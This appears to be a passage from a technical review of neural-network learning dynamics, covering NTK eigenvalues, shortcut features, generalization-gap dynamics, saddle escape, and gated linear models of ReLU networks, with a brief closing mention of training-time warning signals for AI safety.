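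The explanation for the labels starts from two inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle θ. The eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue is (1, −1)/√2, so the label component along it is the difference between the two labels divided by √2. If similar inputs have similar labels, this component is at most of order θ. In a wide ReLU network with L layers, the smaller eigenvalue λ, after normalization, is about Lθ/(2π). The squared label component is therefore at most of order θ², the same order as λ². Because the proof gives only an upper limit, it explains why the label component is small but not why it follows a power law so closely.

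For a wide linear network, the same calculation gives a squared label component of order λ instead of λ², because K is proportional to XᵀX and its smaller normalized eigenvalue is 1 − cos θ, or about θ²/2. For θ = 0.1 and five layers, the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.084 with ReLU and 0.005 without it. A wide ReLU network therefore learns to distinguish examples this similar about 17 times faster than a wide linear one.

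The improved convergence theorem still assumes the lazy regime. Its rate no longer depends on the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, but the required width still does, growing as the 34th power of 1/λ_min with five hidden layers.

### Shortcuts

The eigenvectors of K are also related to the features a network relies on. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied shortcuts, features that predict the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. In a standard example, a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is a shortcut because it matches the type of bird in 95 percent of the training photographs.

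The analysis begins with a wide linear network trained on clustered data. Suppose one cluster holds 95 percent of the examples and another 5 percent, with labels of 1 and −1. The cluster centers are perpendicular and have length 1, and the variance within each cluster is 0.1 in every direction. The eigenvalues for the two centers are then 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the large cluster seven times faster. The imbalance remains after training because the best linear fit puts a weight of 0.90 on the large cluster's direction and −0.33 on the other. An input that combines both centers therefore gets the large cluster's label. With a variance of 0.001, the weights would be 0.999 and −0.98, so the lasting imbalance depends on the spread within the clusters.

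Nonlinear networks behaved similarly. In a two-layer ReLU convolutional network, the output components with large eigenvalues responded mostly to the shortcut, such as a patch in the corner of a digit or the background behind a bird. In a two-dimensional task with four clusters, a ReLU network's decision boundary tilted toward the larger clusters when the variance was substantial, but not when it was very small.

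### From training error to the generalization gap

K determines how fast the training error falls, but not how well the network does on new data. Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, derived an equation for the generalization gap, the test loss minus the training loss, that applies to general deep networks and smooth losses. They approximate the gap by leaving out one example at a time. Let Δ be the average difference between the loss on an example when the network trains without it and when the network trains with it. Then

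dΔ/dt = −cΔ + ε.

The perturbation factor ε pushes the two training runs apart because their data differ by one example. It equals the total variance of the gradient across examples, divided by n − 1. The contraction factor c pulls the runs back together because they share all their other examples.

Ordinary one-layer regression is a good check. With two examples per input dimension and noise of variance 1, c tends to 1/3 and ε to 1/4, so the gap tends to 3/4. This agrees with the classical theory, which gives a test loss of 1 and a training loss of 1/4.

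Solving the equation gives Δ(t) as a quadratic form, r₀ᵀMr₀, where r₀ is the initial residual divided by √n. Yang and Chaudhari call M the effective Gram matrix. Unlike K, M accumulates over the whole training run, but it depends on K through the residual. The gradients shrink as the residual does, so a network that fits its data quickly has less time to build up a gap.

One test of the idea used 2,000 MNIST images, with the task of telling even digits from odd ones. The gap was 0.118 with the true labels and 1.372 with random labels. The 5 percent of eigenvectors of M with the smallest eigenvalues contained 87 percent of the initial residual for the true labels and 8 percent for the random ones. For a small vision transformer on two classes of CIFAR images, the estimated test loss was 0.529 and the measured test loss was 0.546.

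Earlier methods gave much looser numbers, though most of those are guaranteed upper bounds and this is an estimate. It also takes a lot of computation, since the experiments used 100 data sets, each with a few examples removed, and tracked the gradients through training. M can therefore explain a gap only after it has appeared.

### Leaving the origin in smooth networks

All these results come from measuring K. A theory has to predict it, which is easiest when a nonlinear network is still nearly linear. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) works out how long a network with small initial weights stays on its first plateau. It covers networks with one output and smooth activation functions that are zero at zero and increasing there, such as tanh.

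Training a linear network conserves the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers. In a nonlinear network, this difference changes at a rate that depends on a weighted average of zφ′(z) − φ(z) over units and examples, where φ is the activation function and z is a unit's input. This expression is zero for linear units, and for tanh it is about −0.0007 at z = 0.1 and −0.34 at z = 1. The layers therefore remain almost as balanced as in a linear network while the activities stay small.

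The length of the plateau depends on how many layers start small, not on how many there are. Suppose the first r layers start at scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. A chain of ten linear weights shows the effect. The input, the target and the other weights are all 1, ε is 0.01, and the chain escapes when the small weights reach 0.5. To leading order:

| Small weights | K at the start | Time to escape |
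|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.00000003 | 98 |
| 4 | 0.000000000004 | 5,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese prove that smooth nonlinear networks follow the same pattern. For r = 1 the escape time stays bounded as ε shrinks. It grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and as ε^(−(r−2)) for r > 2, the same rates as in a linear network with r layers.

The time is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the average of input times target. Γ is the only property of the data that sets the time scale, provided the other conditions are comparable. In the earlier example, where inputs 1 and −1 both have target 1, the two contributions cancel, so Γ is zero and the theory doesn't apply. A network has to learn such a function through higher-order effects, which take a different amount of time.

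Rawal and DeWeese ran experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, using both constructed targets and the class labels. They fixed an unknown constant from one run and used it to predict the escape times of the other runs, and the predictions were close. When they compared signal measures, Γ was off by 0.8 percent on average, while measures that ignored how the parts of the target reinforce or cancel one another were off by 38 to 49 percent. The predictions also held for finite steps and small batches.

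The theory covers training only up to the end of the first escape. It predicts a single joint departure, even if the target contains several nonlinear features, because a single output gives a single vector of correlations. A linear network with one output behaves the same way. It is still an open question whether the later, truly nonlinear part of learning has its own plateaus.

### ReLU networks as races between linear ones

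A ReLU network is linear on any set of examples that activate the same units. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses this to describe ReLU networks that are far from linear overall. It starts with gated deep linear networks, in which fixed gates open or close linear pathways for each example. Each pathway trains like a deep linear network on the examples that reach it, and learns faster when correlations are strong. If the gates match the on-off pattern of a ReLU network's units, the two networks compute the same outputs throughout training.

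Their smallest task has four examples. The first two coordinates are each 1 or −1, and the label is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal, so no linear rule can predict the label from them. The third coordinate is the label times a number Δ, so a linear rule can use it. The network could learn with one pathway for the two positive examples and one for the two negative ones. The positive inputs are (1, −1, Δ) and (−1, 1, Δ), and the sum of input times target is (0, 0, 2Δ), so the positive pathway has strength 2Δ. The network could instead use a separate pathway for each example, each with strength √(2 + Δ²).

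The strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. The shared pathways learn faster above this value, and the separate ones learn faster below it. ReLU networks with 128 hidden units followed whichever pathways were faster, and their loss curves closely matched the exact solutions. At Δ = 0.5 the network therefore learns a nonlinear rule even though a linear one would work.

In a larger task, the network had to output the properties of an object in one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context and others were specific to one. Jarvis and colleagues found that the network developed one pathway that was always active and three that were each active in two contexts. A gated network with one pathway per context learned more slowly and didn't match the original network. A pathway that serves two contexts is trained on more examples, so its correlations are stronger and it learns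 faster than a pathway that serves one. With four and five contexts, the pathways were active in all contexts but one.

Adding a second hidden layer weakened the match. The runs differed because their weights aligned with the data at different times, which violates an assumption of the theory. The typical curves of the linear and nonlinear networks still agreed.

For any ReLU network, one can build a gated network that imitates it by copying the activity of every unit. This description is useful only if a few pathways are enough, and Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that with many pathways it would be as hard to interpret as the original network. The theory also takes the gates as given. One can guess them for a small task or extract them from a trained network, but nobody can yet derive them in advance for large networks.

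### How much linear networks teach

Simon and colleagues, several of whom produced results described in earlier sections, make the strongest case for studying linear networks. They compare these networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solve exactly to build intuition about systems they can't solve. Nonlinear networks share linear networks' saddles, sudden transitions, oscillations at large step sizes and dependence on the initial weights. They also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, much as linear networks learn strong modes first. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper for the claim that linear networks keep these behaviors. In that paper, Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues argued that theorists should solve models with linear layers first.

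Critics point out that a linear network can't compute nonlinear functions, which is the main purpose of depth. It can't compute the label in the four-example task without the third coordinate, and it can't give the same nonzero answer to 1 and −1. The three-context task is a small example of the context-dependent reasoning that Saxe and colleagues themselves said a linear network can't capture. The exact results also require conditions that practical training doesn't provide, such as whitened inputs and aligned initial weights.

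Whether a behavior carries over depends largely on its cause. Plateaus, balance between layers and the effect of depth on training speed come from multiplying weights together, which nonlinear networks also do. There is good evidence that these behaviors carry over, at least early in training when the weights start small. Which features a nonlinear network learns depends on which units are active for which examples, and linear networks don't switch units on and off. Gated networks reproduce part of this effect, but only on small structured tasks.

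Frozen-kernel models, by contrast, are nonlinear in the data but can't learn features. Simon and colleagues note that these models often predict that learning requires far more data than real networks use. For targets that depend on only a few directions of the input, theorists have proved that trained nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernel methods. Simon and colleagues therefore list solvable models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights as an open problem. Existing models of this kind each capture one mechanism, and no common framework connects them.

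Solvable models are useful to AI safety researchers who want to recognize during training that a network is about to acquire a new ability. In a setting where the true state of learning can be computed exactly, Corlouer and colleagues found that gradient noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode, which makes the peak a candidate warning sign.
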